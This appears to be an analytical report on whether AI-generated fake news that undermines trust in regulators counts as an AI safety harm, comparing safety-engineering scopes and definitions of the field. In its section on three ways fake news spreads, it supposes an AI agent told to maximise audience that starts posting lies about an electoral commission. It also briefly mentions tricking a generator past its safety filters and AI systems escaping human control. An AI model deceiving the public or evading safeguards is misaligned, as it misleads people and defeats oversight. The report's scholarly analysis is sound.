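# Whether AI-generated fake news that erodes trust in independent regulators counts as an AI safety harm

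## The question and who has to answer it

AI safety is a field of research and engineering concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but people who work in it disagree about which harms it covers. Few would dispute that it covers a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Harm to public life is harder to classify because the damage is to what people believe, not to their bodies. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024), two safety engineers at the University of York, give their colleagues one such case: "A generative AI system that spreads fake news, eroding confidence in independent regulators". This report calls this the regulator case and asks whether it falls within AI safety or belongs to another field, such as AI ethics or media policy.

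Ibrahim Habli is research director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York, and John McDermid is its director. Habli has worked on safety with the National Health Service and Jaguar Land Rover. McDermid has been a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, so he has inside knowledge of the kind of body the scenario concerns. They published the article on 16 May 2024 in *Safety Systems*, the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The club's members are engineers, academics, suppliers and regulators who deal with air traffic control, railway signalling, nuclear power stations or medical equipment. For most of them, safety has always meant preventing death, injury and physical damage. Habli and McDermid asked whether safety could realistically include less tangible harms from AI. They offered six scenarios, starting with the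 regulator case, and five ways of drawing the boundary.

### The terms of the case

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) defines generative AI as the class of AI systems that make new content, such as text, images, music or code, from patterns learned in training data. ChatGPT is a familiar example. A false sentence from such a system can be as fluent as a true one. *The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele) adds that conversation with these systems resembles conversation with a person, and that users may come to assume the output is accurate, much as they would trust a human speaker.

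"Fake news" once had a fairly exact meaning. The media researchers Derakhshan and Wardle (2017) recall that it referred to websites that copied the design of professional news sites and carried wholly invented stories. Politicians then began to use the phrase for reporting they disliked. A UK parliamentary inquiry, quoted by University of Sheffield researchers, found that the phrase had no agreed definition and advised the government to stop using it. Wardle also objects to the phrase in *Misunderstanding misinformation*, arguing that most of the misleading material online was genuine content out of context and rarely looked like news.

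Researchers mostly prefer the terms disinformation and misinformation to fake news. Wardle (2019) uses disinformation for intentionally false content that its makers design to cause harm, and misinformation for false content that people share without realising it is false. Because intent is difficult to establish from outside, a research review from the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, suggests that it may be best to discuss the two together. The old sense of fake news, false content that passes for news, fits the regulator case well enough. It excludes a true story about a regulator's blunder, however much confidence the story destroys.

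An independent regulator is a public body that sets or enforces rules at arm's length from ministers and from the industry it oversees. A medicines agency decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, then monitors it for side effects. An aviation authority certifies aircraft, licenses crews and sets the rules for flying. An electoral commission runs elections or polices party spending on them, depending on the country. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) compares a regulator to a referee who must balance competing interests without favouring any. According to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), distance from government and industry can strengthen confidence that decisions are impartial.

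Regulators differ in how independent they are. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* scores the independence of energy, communications, transport and water regulators from 0 to 6. The average score barely changed, from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023. Independent panels helped nominate the leaders of only 46% of these regulators.

A regulator's degree of independence matters because confidence in the regulator may or may not be deserved. Coleman and colleagues cite John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that someone will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. A patient who takes a newly approved drug trusts the medicines agency in this sense, since she cannot check the trial data herself. But more trust is not always better. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of savers who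 handed their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy.

Trust in a regulator is warranted when the regulator is competent, honest and reliable in the matter concerned. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, hold that warranted trust brings practical benefits, and that warranted distrust does too, because it protects people from institutions that would fail them. Habli and McDermid do not specify whether the regulators in their scenario deserve the confidence they lose. An invented scandal destroys something of value if the agency does its job well, but if the agency is controlled by the industry it regulates, the scandal might leave people with roughly the right attitude for a wrong reason.

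Safety engineers also use some everyday words in a stricter sense. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from intolerable risk, as judged by society's current values. For example, a crack in a turbine blade is a hazard, and the injuries when the blade breaks are the harm. The risk stays low as long as inspectors find most cracks in time.

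The guide breaks the probability of harm into three elements: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the regulator case, exposure would be the number of people who see the false story, the event would be their believing it and acting on it, and a prompt correction might limit what follows. The harm itself is harder to identify. Lost confidence is neither an injury nor damage to property, so under the ISO/IEC definition it can only be something that leads to harm. Britain's product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has adopted a wider definition, with a note extending it to mental, social and economic effects and to the loss of a benefit. Under that wording, lost confidence could count as a harm in its own right.

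### Three ways to spread fake news

Habli and McDermid's verb, "spreads", covers three different chains of events, and a person can reasonably give a different answer for each.

Someone may use an AI system to deceive people on purpose. Suppose a campaigner who wants to discredit a medicines agency asks a text generator for fifty versions of an invented story about hidden deaths, asks an image generator for a forged internal letter, and posts them all. The system has done what its user wanted, and because the user intends to deceive, the result is disinformation. Safety engineers have traditionally left deliberate harm to security specialists. Habli and McDermid regard that division as outdated, since an attacker who gets into a power station's control network can cause an industrial accident, and they think AI blurs it further. The ISO/IEC guide also has engineers plan for "reasonably foreseeable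 misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

False statements can also come from a system that nobody is trying to misuse. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot whether the aviation authority has grounded a certain aircraft, and the chatbot describes a ruling that was never made, because the words fit the patterns it has learned. The traveller believes it and tells others. This is misinformation, and it resembles an ordinary malfunction because neither the chatbot's maker nor its user wanted it.

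The remaining possibility is that the system does the posting itself. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human supervision. Such an agent could open accounts, write false posts about an electoral commission, answer the people who object and adjust its next posts to whatever drew attention. Someone may have ordered that campaign, in which case the agent does the work of paid trolls. Or its operator may have asked for something else, such as the largest possible audience, and the agent may have started using false stories to reach it. In that case no human intended to deceive anyone, but the operator set a careless goal.

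Published classifications of AI risk separate these chains in similar ways, though none was built for this case. The International AI Safety Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as Silva (2026) notes in *Whose Safety?*. The campaigner's forgeries would be malicious use and the chatbot's imaginary ruling a malfunction, while the resulting loss of confidence in a public institution looks like a systemic risk whatever its cause. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe three ways dangerous AI capabilities might cause mass harm: malicious people, failure of the AI system, and misaligned systems, whose goals depart from human ones. These closely match the three chains, although the scheme concerns very large harms and the agent that lies to win an audience is a small example of misalignment.

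### Four people who have to decide

No single authority decides what AI safety includes. The question comes up in at least four kinds of work, and the answer has different consequences in each.

An engineer responsible for a product faces this question when listing its hazards. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, the engineer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then the hazards, then estimates the risk from each and reduces it until it is tolerable. A hazard left off the list is neither estimated nor tested. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, if damage to confidence in the medicines agency counts as a safety harm, the engineer has to measure how often the chatbot misreports the agency's decisions, and needs advice from people who study public trust as well as from doctors. If it does not count, someone may still fix the same errors, but as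 a matter of product quality, which ISO/IEC treats separately from safety, and probably with less urgency.

An AI laboratory faces the question when it writes its safety framework, the policy that commits it to test its models for certain dangerous capabilities and to act when a model crosses a threshold. Silva finds that these frameworks converge on three concerns: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control over the AI itself. A laboratory that added fake news about regulators would have to build a test for it and find experts who could say what score is dangerous, which is far from obvious for this harm. According to Silva, the frameworks also affect research outside the company, because they determine which evaluations get built, and those evaluations influence which research can get funded and published.

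Government institutes examine models on the public's behalf and advise ministers. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started in 2023 with a wide remit that, as quoted by Fearnley and colleagues, included "future societal harms", among them a system's influence on democracy. For an institute like this, the answer determines which properties of a model its staff study, which outside research it commissions, and whose warnings reach a minister. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, with a chance to read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts put false information among the five most severe risks for the next five years. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to the developers of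 general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The rating covers false information of every kind, though, so it doesn't show how much attention an institute should give to the part that damages regulators.

Funders and conferences decide whether this kind of fake news counts as a safety harm whenever they sort proposals and papers into programmes. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, with a deliberately narrow definition of safety that matches the laboratories' frameworks. Silva put misinformation under ethics, where it was the main topic of 187 papers, and none of the 19 safety topics was about it. That placement reflects Silva's choice of definition, so it cannot show where the subject belongs. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the period, while ethics stayed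 between 5% and 7%, so a doctoral student working on fake news about regulators would be inside the fast-growing field under one definition and outside it under another.

The label also affects which experts are consulted. Roytburg (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. A funder that files the regulator case under safety and picks reviewers through safety researchers' contacts could easily miss the people who have studied misinformation longest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue more generally in *What Is AI Safety?* that disciplinary boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them governments treat as experts. The dispute over the label is also a contest for resources, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the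 Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe AI safety and AI ethics as struggling over scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding.

### The order of the decision

All four can make the decision in the same order, starting with the definition of safety, because it determines what evidence they need. Someone who counts only injuries has to find out whether lost confidence in regulators leads to injuries, while someone who also counts social harm only has to find out whether confidence falls. They can choose from the five scopes of safety described by Habli and McDermid and the competing definitions among AI researchers, some of whom reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes.

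The next step is to find out whether AI-generated fake news about regulators reaches people and lowers their trust, then whether lower trust leads to injury, and how much. That evidence makes the objections to a broad scope easier to judge, since several of them depend on whether anyone can measure the harm. Anyone who still wants to include the regulator case must then settle who is responsible for it, because a harm can belong to AI safety without belonging to every safety team. The last step is to choose controls and write the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context.

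## Applying the five scopes proposed by safety engineers

The five scopes that Habli and McDermid offer are variations on a definition of safety that engineers have used, with small changes, for about fifty years. William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a book based on a study under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences, defines a thing as safe if its risks are acceptable. In *Public safety*, an editorial for the magazine *Physics Today*, Harold L. Davis (1976) explained that scientists can only measure or estimate a risk, and the public or its representatives must then decide whether to accept it. For example, an engineer may estimate how often a ladder will collapse, but whether it is safe enough depends on what risk people will accept.

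The ISO/IEC guide's definition of safety rests on the same idea, as does the one in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment under control. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) find nearly the same wording in the car industry's standards. The IEC's official introduction to IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), adds that the risk is of physical injury or damage to people's health, either directly or indirectly through damage to property or the environment.

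The introduction gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers might find that a brake must engage before an operator lifts the cover more than 5 mm and must stop the blade within one second. How reliable the brake has to be depends on how badly the blade could injure someone and how often people lift the cover. Engineers can measure or estimate every quantity in this calculation.

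Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the definition to AI almost unchanged, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This does not specify which kinds of harm count or how remote a cause may be, and the five scopes differ on both points.

### The core harms

The core harms in safety engineering have traditionally been physical or severe psychological injury to people, and damage to property and the environment. According to Habli and McDermid, safety-critical industries have begun over the past two decades to recognise psychological harm, such as burnout among air traffic controllers and clinicians, and more recently pollution and ecological damage.

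Fearnley and colleagues give several reasons why safety has stayed centred on physical harm. Nearly everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, so a regulator can act against it without taking a political side. Injuries and breakages are also easier to observe and count than less tangible harms, and in ordinary speech "safe" mostly refers to the body. Older technical systems could also do little other damage, because they followed fixed rules, usually served one industry and had few connections to anything outside it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which were largely closed systems whose failures had clear thresholds and well-understood causes.

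AI has weakened only the last of these reasons. A text generator can reach people in every country and on every subject, so it can do kinds of damage that a reactor's control system could not. But injuries are still easier to count than lost confidence, and people still disagree less about whether injuries are bad. Fearnley and Habli regard the recent widening of "safety" as concept creep, the gradual stretching of words for harm, and take no position on whether it is an improvement overall. They also point out that safety engineers did not necessarily ignore social injustice in the past, but treated it as a secondary or contributory concern when they dealt with it.

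### Six scenarios and five scopes

Habli and McDermid apply their five scopes to six scenarios, A to F, and the regulator case is A. Option 1, the broad scope, counts ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms as safety harms in themselves. Option 2, the traditional focus, counts only the core harms. The other three also count progressively more of what leads to core harms. Option 3, the refined focus, includes a wider harm such as discrimination when the final outcome is a core harm. Option 4, direct causation, adds wider harms that directly cause a core harm. Option 5, the comprehensive approach, adds contextual causes, which are conditions that make a core harm more likely without producing it directly.

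| Scenario | 1. Broad scope | 2. Traditional focus | 3. Refined focus | 4. Direct causation | 5. Comprehensive approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Generative AI spreads fake news and erodes confidence in independent regulators (the regulator case) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| B. A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| C. An autonomous car misclassifies stop signs and causes collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
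| D. A clinical decision-support system weakens trust in clinicians' judgement | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. A health screening system does as well as existing services overall but worse for patients with dark skin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F. AI-generated content on social media undermines confidence in election results | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The screening system (E) does not qualify under the traditional focus, even though a missed cancer can kill, probably because it does at least as well as the service it replaces, so its total risk looks acceptable. Braun and colleagues point out that a system can have a good overall balance of risk and still behave unacceptably under specific conditions. Under the refined focus, an engineer also has to look at which patients bear the risk.

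AI-generated fake news that erodes trust in regulators qualifies only under option 1, as a harm in itself, and option 5, because the loss of trust makes some injury more likely. A safety team that relies on option 5 has to be able to say which injury and how the loss of trust would lead to it.

Habli and McDermid reject option 2 as too narrow. They think option 1 gives a holistic view but expect it to overwhelm current safety methods. For example, to treat lost confidence the same way as the blade, an engineer would need a measure of confidence, a scale for ranking a given loss of it against a broken arm, and a level of loss that society tolerates.

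*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the technical definition of risk does not prevent a wider scope. Engineers can still combine the probability of harm with its severity, and widen "harm" to include violations of things people value, such as mobility or legality. This answers the worry in principle, but an engineer would still have to decide how much of the new harm is acceptable. Braun and colleagues describe a gap between society's moral ideas and criteria that engineers can apply, and that gap exists even for physical injury. Option 1 is therefore hard to use when certifying a product. A funder or a government institute that only has to decide what to study could use it more easily.

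Option 5 seems the most promising to Habli and McDermid. It keeps the focus on the core harms, deals explicitly with fairness, and treats harms such as misinformation as contributing factors. They regard this as a balance between scope and feasibility.

### Testing option 5 on regulators and elections

Safety engineering already recognizes indirect harm. Under IEC's definition, an injury counts even when it reaches people through damage to property or the environment, as when a chemical leak poisons a river and then the people who drink from it. Option 5 also includes harm that reaches people through what they believe. This is harder to predict than harm through physical damage, which matters in the scenarios where AI damages trust.

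Three of the six scenarios are about a loss of trust, whether in clinicians (D), regulators (A) or election results (F). Option 4 covers the clinician scenario, but only option 5 covers the regulator scenario, and it is doubtful whether even option 5 covers the election scenario. Since all three involve the same kind of damage, the difference must lie in how far that damage is from an injury or how well anyone can trace the connection. Habli and McDermid say only that the direct impact of the election scenario, like that of the biased sentencing system (B), is harder to establish.

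One plausible reason the regulator case qualifies is that the word "regulator" brings to mind a body with a protective job. Many regulators protect people from particular hazards, such as a poison or a machine, and an election result does not. Someone who stops believing a medicines agency, for example, may refuse a treatment that would have helped, or buy an unapproved one online.

But some regulators have little to do with physical safety. A statistics regulator checks that official figures are sound. If an AI system spread a story that the regulator had covered up false unemployment figures, people might argue about the economy or vote differently, but it would be hard to identify any resulting injury. An advertising regulator spends much of its time on misleading claims about prices or cosmetics, where a loss of confidence would rarely hurt anyone physically. But it may also rule on advertisements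 for slimming pills or unproven cures, and a false story about one of those rulings could lead someone to take something dangerous, so the answer for this regulator depends on what the story is about.

Even when a regulator controls a deadly hazard, public trust may matter a great deal or hardly at all. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft whether or not passengers trust the authority, because airlines have to obey. A medicines agency can ban a drug in the same way, but it cannot make patients take the drugs it has approved. A false story could therefore cause more physical harm by reducing trust in the medicines agency than in the aviation authority. If the medicines agency has been approving dangerous drugs, though, the story might even prevent injuries.

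The election scenario is not always further from injury than the regulator case. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump who believed that he had been robbed of the presidency broke into the US Capitol, and more than a hundred police officers were hurt that day. The false claims about that election did not need generative AI, but the attack shows how quickly lost confidence in a result can end in violence. Electoral commissions are also regulators, so a forged report that one had destroyed ballots would fit the regulator case and the election scenario equally well, and the table would give both "yes" and "perhaps" for it.

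Option 5 therefore works better for judging a particular story about a particular regulator than for judging regulators in general. The person applying it can ask what hazard the regulator controls, who acts on what it says, and what those people would do if they stopped believing it. For a rumour that a medicines agency hid deaths from a vaccine, the hazard is the disease, the people who act on the agency's statements are parents, and some of them would leave their children unvaccinated. Evidence would be needed to say how many. For the statistics regulator, the answers soon become guesswork, so its entry in the table should be "perhaps".

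Option 5 also leaves open who should reduce the risk. In Braun and colleagues' model, an entity causes a risk in a context, which developers usually take as given. A drug company, for example, assumes that patients listen to the medicines agency. A text generator that spreads fake news changes that context, although its developer has nothing to do with the drug. The loss of trust is therefore part of the context for the drug company but an effect of the product for the AI developer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment depends on where one draws the boundary of the system and on who is looking.

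In a later paper, Fearnley and colleagues, including Habli and McDermid, were more cautious. They would add psychological harm to the traditional physical harms, but they advise against assessing systemic harms, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions, as safety harms in their own right. They place social and political harms under ethical AI, a wider category that includes safe AI. This rules out option 1 for the regulator case. It does not strictly rule out option 5, because they want safety teams to give priority to risks that result in physical or psychological harm, and lost confidence in a medicines agency might cause such harm.

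One of their practical objections to systemic harms also applies to option 5. They argue that the risk is very difficult to identify, analyse and evaluate because such harms are often indirect and slow, and because politics, culture and economics influence them. An engineer who counts lost trust only as a cause of injury still has to estimate how often it leads to injury. This is much easier for the vaccine rumour than for a general decline of trust in public bodies, which is another reason to apply option 5 case by case.

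### Safety incident or security event

Engineers have also divided harms by intent. Habli classes unintended harm as a safety accident or incident, and malicious harm as a security event. He specifies malice, not just intent, because the expected benefit may justify an intended harm, such as a surgeon's incision. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to find out how things can go wrong by accident, while security engineers draw attack trees, which map the routes an adversary could take.

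Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use the example of a message sent over a noisy line to explain why safety and security need different methods. The sender can attach a checksum, a short code computed from the message, so that the receiver notices if noise has garbled it. But a forger who changes the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender and receiver need a secret key to stop the forger.

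When the chatbot tells a traveller about an aviation ruling that was never made, nobody means to deceive, so Habli's rule clearly classes any resulting harm as a safety incident. Lin and colleagues likewise treat wrong medical advice from a language model with gaps in its training data as a safety problem. Their definition of AI safety covers unintended harm to institutions as well as to individuals and environments, so it could include the chatbot's invented ruling even if no one was injured.

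If an operator asks an AI agent only for the largest possible audience and the agent starts lying about an electoral commission, the case belongs in the same category as the chatbot. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the accidental sources of harm, and no person in this example intended harm. If the operator ordered the lies, the agent is a tool and the campaign is a security event.

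The campaigner's use of a text generator to invent claims of hidden deaths also looks like an obvious security event, but the classification depends largely on which harm is meant. He wants people to stop trusting the medicines agency. He may not want anyone to die after refusing a treatment. Under option 1, the harm is the loss of trust, which he intended. Under option 5, the harm is the death. If he did not intend it, then by Habli's rule it could be a safety accident with a deliberate lie among its causes.

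The campaigner's case also fits badly into Lin and colleagues' definitions. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. If the campaigner has to trick the generator into ignoring its safety filters, he has attacked it, and Lin and colleagues give disinformation obtained this way as an example of a security problem. If the generator writes what he asks for, nobody has attacked the system, but the harm is not unintended either.

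Deception can also start out deliberate and become accidental. A chatbot might find the campaigner's forged letter online and repeat it to a patient who asked an honest question. Lin and colleagues allow for such mixtures, since they describe security failures that lead to safety failures. A safety team that sees only the chatbot's answer may be unable to tell that someone planted the story.

Much writing on AI risk separates false information by cause in a similar way. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in the literature, records whether each description presents an AI system or a human as the cause. AI was presented as the cause of 87% of the risks in the category for false or misleading information. Humans were presented as the cause of 72% of the risks in a category that combines disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. These figures measure how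 people write about the risks, so they do not show which cause produces more fake news about regulators.

A campaign can be a security event and still belong on a safety engineer's list of hazards. The third edition of IEC's general standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), had passed the close of voting by 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition sets requirements on malicious action only for hazard and risk analysis, and refers engineers to separate security standards for more. It applies to electronic systems that carry out safety functions. A news-writing generator does not carry out such functions, so the standard can serve only as a model here. Braun and colleagues go further and consider it mandatory to include malicious action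 in safety engineering, even though they do not attribute the risk from an attack to the system itself. On either approach, a safety team that accepts the regulator case would list the campaigner's forgeries as a hazard and could still leave much of the defence to security specialists.

Habli does not think the choice of label should decide whether anyone deals with a harm. He lists misinformation and threats to democratic institutions among the harms covered by an expansive definition of AI safety. He considers them significant whether they are classed as AI safety or as responsible or ethical AI, and he wants engineers to consider them systematically and include them in safety work "where causally relevant", a condition close to option 5. He is also concerned that a safety measure can itself do social harm by restricting freedom or worsening inequality. For instance, a filter that blocked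 every hostile story about a medicines agency would stop some fake news but could also silence patients reporting real side effects.

Habli's account of acceptable risk suggests another argument for including the regulator case, though he does not make it himself. He holds that the people affected by an AI system, or representatives they trust, should help judge whether its risks are acceptable, and he gives regulators as an example of such representatives. If patients lose confidence in a medicines agency, it can no longer make that judgement for them, and under Lowrance's definition the judgement is part of what makes a drug safe. The argument does not depend on any particular injury. It would apply equally to the election scenario, because elected politicians also represent the public. It is unlikely to persuade an engineer who counts only core harms, since losing trust in the agency that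 approved a drug does not make the drug more toxic.

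## Choosing among the definitions that divide AI researchers

Safety engineers usually start from a product and work out which harms its maker has to prevent. AI researchers disagree about the scope of AI safety as a whole field, and therefore about which research projects, experts and grants belong to it. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini have made a detailed case for a broad definition. How the field is defined matters most to funders and government institutes, but a laboratory that keeps its safety and ethics teams in separate departments also relies on such a definition.

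### Three definitions of the field

They defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and kind of harm don't matter, so projects on racial bias in hiring software and on AI systems that could help terrorists make a pathogen both qualify.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many AI safety researchers would agree with this definition if they saw it, but they doubt that the field follows it. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which governs how they use the word. If a funder announces that it supports all work on harm from AI but turns down every proposal about misinformation, its manifest concept is the Safety Conception and its operative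 concept is narrower.

One narrower concept is the Catastrophic Conception, under which AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future AI systems. Two papers provide evidence that researchers hold it. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or a permanent loss of human power. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community and found that its members generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events".

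Under the other, the Engineering Conception, work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. This conception limits which methods count but not which harms, whereas Habli and McDermid's five scopes limit the harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hope to unite AI ethics and AI safety within a sociotechnical safety engineering that studies a machine together with the people and institutions around it. Weidinger and colleagues count misinformation among the harms to assess, so an engineering definition need not be limited to a narrow range of harms.

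### Which definition would do the most good

To choose among the three, Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method in philosophy that judges a concept by how well it serves its purposes and improves it where it falls short. They think a definition of AI safety should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together and help reduce harm from AI. They accept that a definition affects harm only indirectly, by influencing funding and the choice of experts.

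AI safety includes both philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and technical methods for spotting unusual inputs to a model, so it is hard to explain why the research belongs together. The aim of preventing harm from AI connects it. The Catastrophic Conception would leave out much everyday safety work, since most experiments use present systems and few of the techniques depend on how large the harm is. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because its training text contained both. Some of the catastrophes researchers list, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are also larger versions of harms that other researchers already study. The Engineering Conception would leave out the arguments about power-seeking, because no engineering method is well suited to settling them.

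This shows that work on large and small harms uses the same tools, but fields that share tools can have different aims. Cancer research is a coherent field even though its researchers use the same microscopes and statistics as other biologists. Someone who holds the Catastrophic Conception can say that a technique belongs to AI safety when researchers use it to prevent a catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that two papers could then report similar experiments, yet only the one that mentioned future systems would count as safety research. But their own definition also depends on a project's aim. If one team ran an experiment to reduce harm and another ran the same experiment to make a product faster, only the first would be doing safety research by their definition.

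To judge which definition would best reduce harm, they compare three imagined research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much each is expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult experts according to what they know about reducing it. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count towards the ranking. In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but only projects that use recognisable engineering methods are ranked. They conclude that the Safe Scenario would reduce harm most, because each of the others automatically gives low priority to some projects that would help and ignores some experts who know how to help.

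The comparison almost guarantees this result, because a community that considers every harm can choose any project a specialised one can, and so will do at least as well if it judges projects equally well. Whether it would judge them as well is the point in dispute, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini mostly assume that it would. The one reason they offer is that researchers who understand society as well as technology may also have new ideas about catastrophes.

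Other writers on the definition of safety have not settled the matter. Fearnley and Habli cite the argument but decline to defend a definition of their own. The narrower proposal by Fearnley, Habli, McDermid and others puts social and political harms under ethical AI. It conflicts with the Safety Conception less than it seems to, because it concerns what an engineer should assess in a product, while the Safety Conception concerns what a field should study. A government institute could fund research on fake news about regulators while an engineer testing a chatbot counted only injuries.

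### Whether lost trust is the right kind of harm

At first sight, the Safety Conception clearly seems to cover the regulator case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that misinformation and distortions of the democratic process clearly belong to AI safety, although researchers often treat these topics as marginal. A project to measure how often chatbots invent rulings by a medicines agency qualifies because it aims to reduce a harm from AI.

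But they also answer the worry that their definition covers everything, and their answer excludes some of the regulator case. They say that work on power and legitimacy does not naturally concern the reduction of harm. Nor does work that seeks justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, or that uses AI to create new forms of political representation. In a footnote, they add a more general rule that safety research assumes the outcome it studies is harmful, and that someone with enough information could measure whether the outcome occurs when people use the system. Work that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field.

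Lost trust in a regulator does not by itself meet the condition about harm, because the regulator may not deserve trust. A more exact description, in which a false story makes people stop trusting a regulator that deserves their trust, comes closer to meeting it. Few people would call that harmless. Even someone who wanted to abolish the medicines agency would find it hard to argue that patients should turn against it because of a forged letter.

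The measurement condition is fairly weak, because it only requires that measurement be possible in principle. Researchers can ask people how much they trust an agency, show some of them an invented story and ask again. The survey cannot show whether the agency deserved that trust, so researchers also need a separate check on its competence and honesty. For a medicines agency, doctors can compare its past approvals with later evidence on side effects. Where political parties dispute whether an electoral commission is independent, there may be no check that both sides accept, and then not everyone would recognise a measured fall in trust as a harm.

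Under the Safety Conception, therefore, a study of how false stories damage confidence in a reliable agency is safety research. A study of whether the agency should have its powers, or who should control it, is about legitimacy and belongs to political philosophy or public administration. Safety researchers still need at least a partial answer to such questions before they can call the lost trust a harm. A funder that adopts this definition could address this by requiring applicants to name the regulator and give evidence that it is reliable on the subject of the false stories.

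A project also has to aim at harm from AI. A general study of why people trust public bodies would not qualify. Training an agency's staff to answer rumours would be a mixed case, because it would also help against stories written by people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several disciplines at once, so a funder could accept the proposal without first deciding what share of the rumours AI wrote.

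### The argument for concentrating on catastrophes

The comparison of three communities does not fully answer the reasons for holding the Catastrophic Conception. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, notes that humans control their future because they are more capable than other species. In a passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, he warns that AI systems may become more capable than humans at the tasks that keep humans in control. If the systems' goals conflicted with human goals, humanity could lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Unlike a false story about an aviation authority, which a society can correct, that loss of control might be permanent.

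The same people stress that no method yet exists for ensuring that an AI system's goals are compatible with human ones. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas's *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023), these people worry that working only on present harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues for a wider field, but acknowledges that the size of the stakes is a popular reason for restricting AI safety to existential risks.

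High stakes alone do not justify a narrow definition of AI safety, since medicine covers both plagues and sprained ankles. A stronger argument is that psychologists, media researchers, fact-checkers and the regulators themselves already study false stories, while hardly anyone outside AI safety works on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more or can do more than its supervisors. If one of the few people who can make progress on scalable oversight spends a year on chatbots' mistakes about medicines instead, media researchers cannot take over that person's work.

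Research on extinction seems scarce in the published literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, and *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction of them dealt explicitly with extinction. The review's search ended in November 2023 and did not cover online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of that discussion takes place. AI safety as a whole is not short of researchers compared with AI ethics. Among 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. If there is a shortage, it is in particular problems within AI safety, and a funder could protect research on those problems without redefining the whole field.

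Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic research would lose only its automatic priority in the Safe Scenario. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other research did. They suspect that it would not reduce harm more, but they give no estimate.

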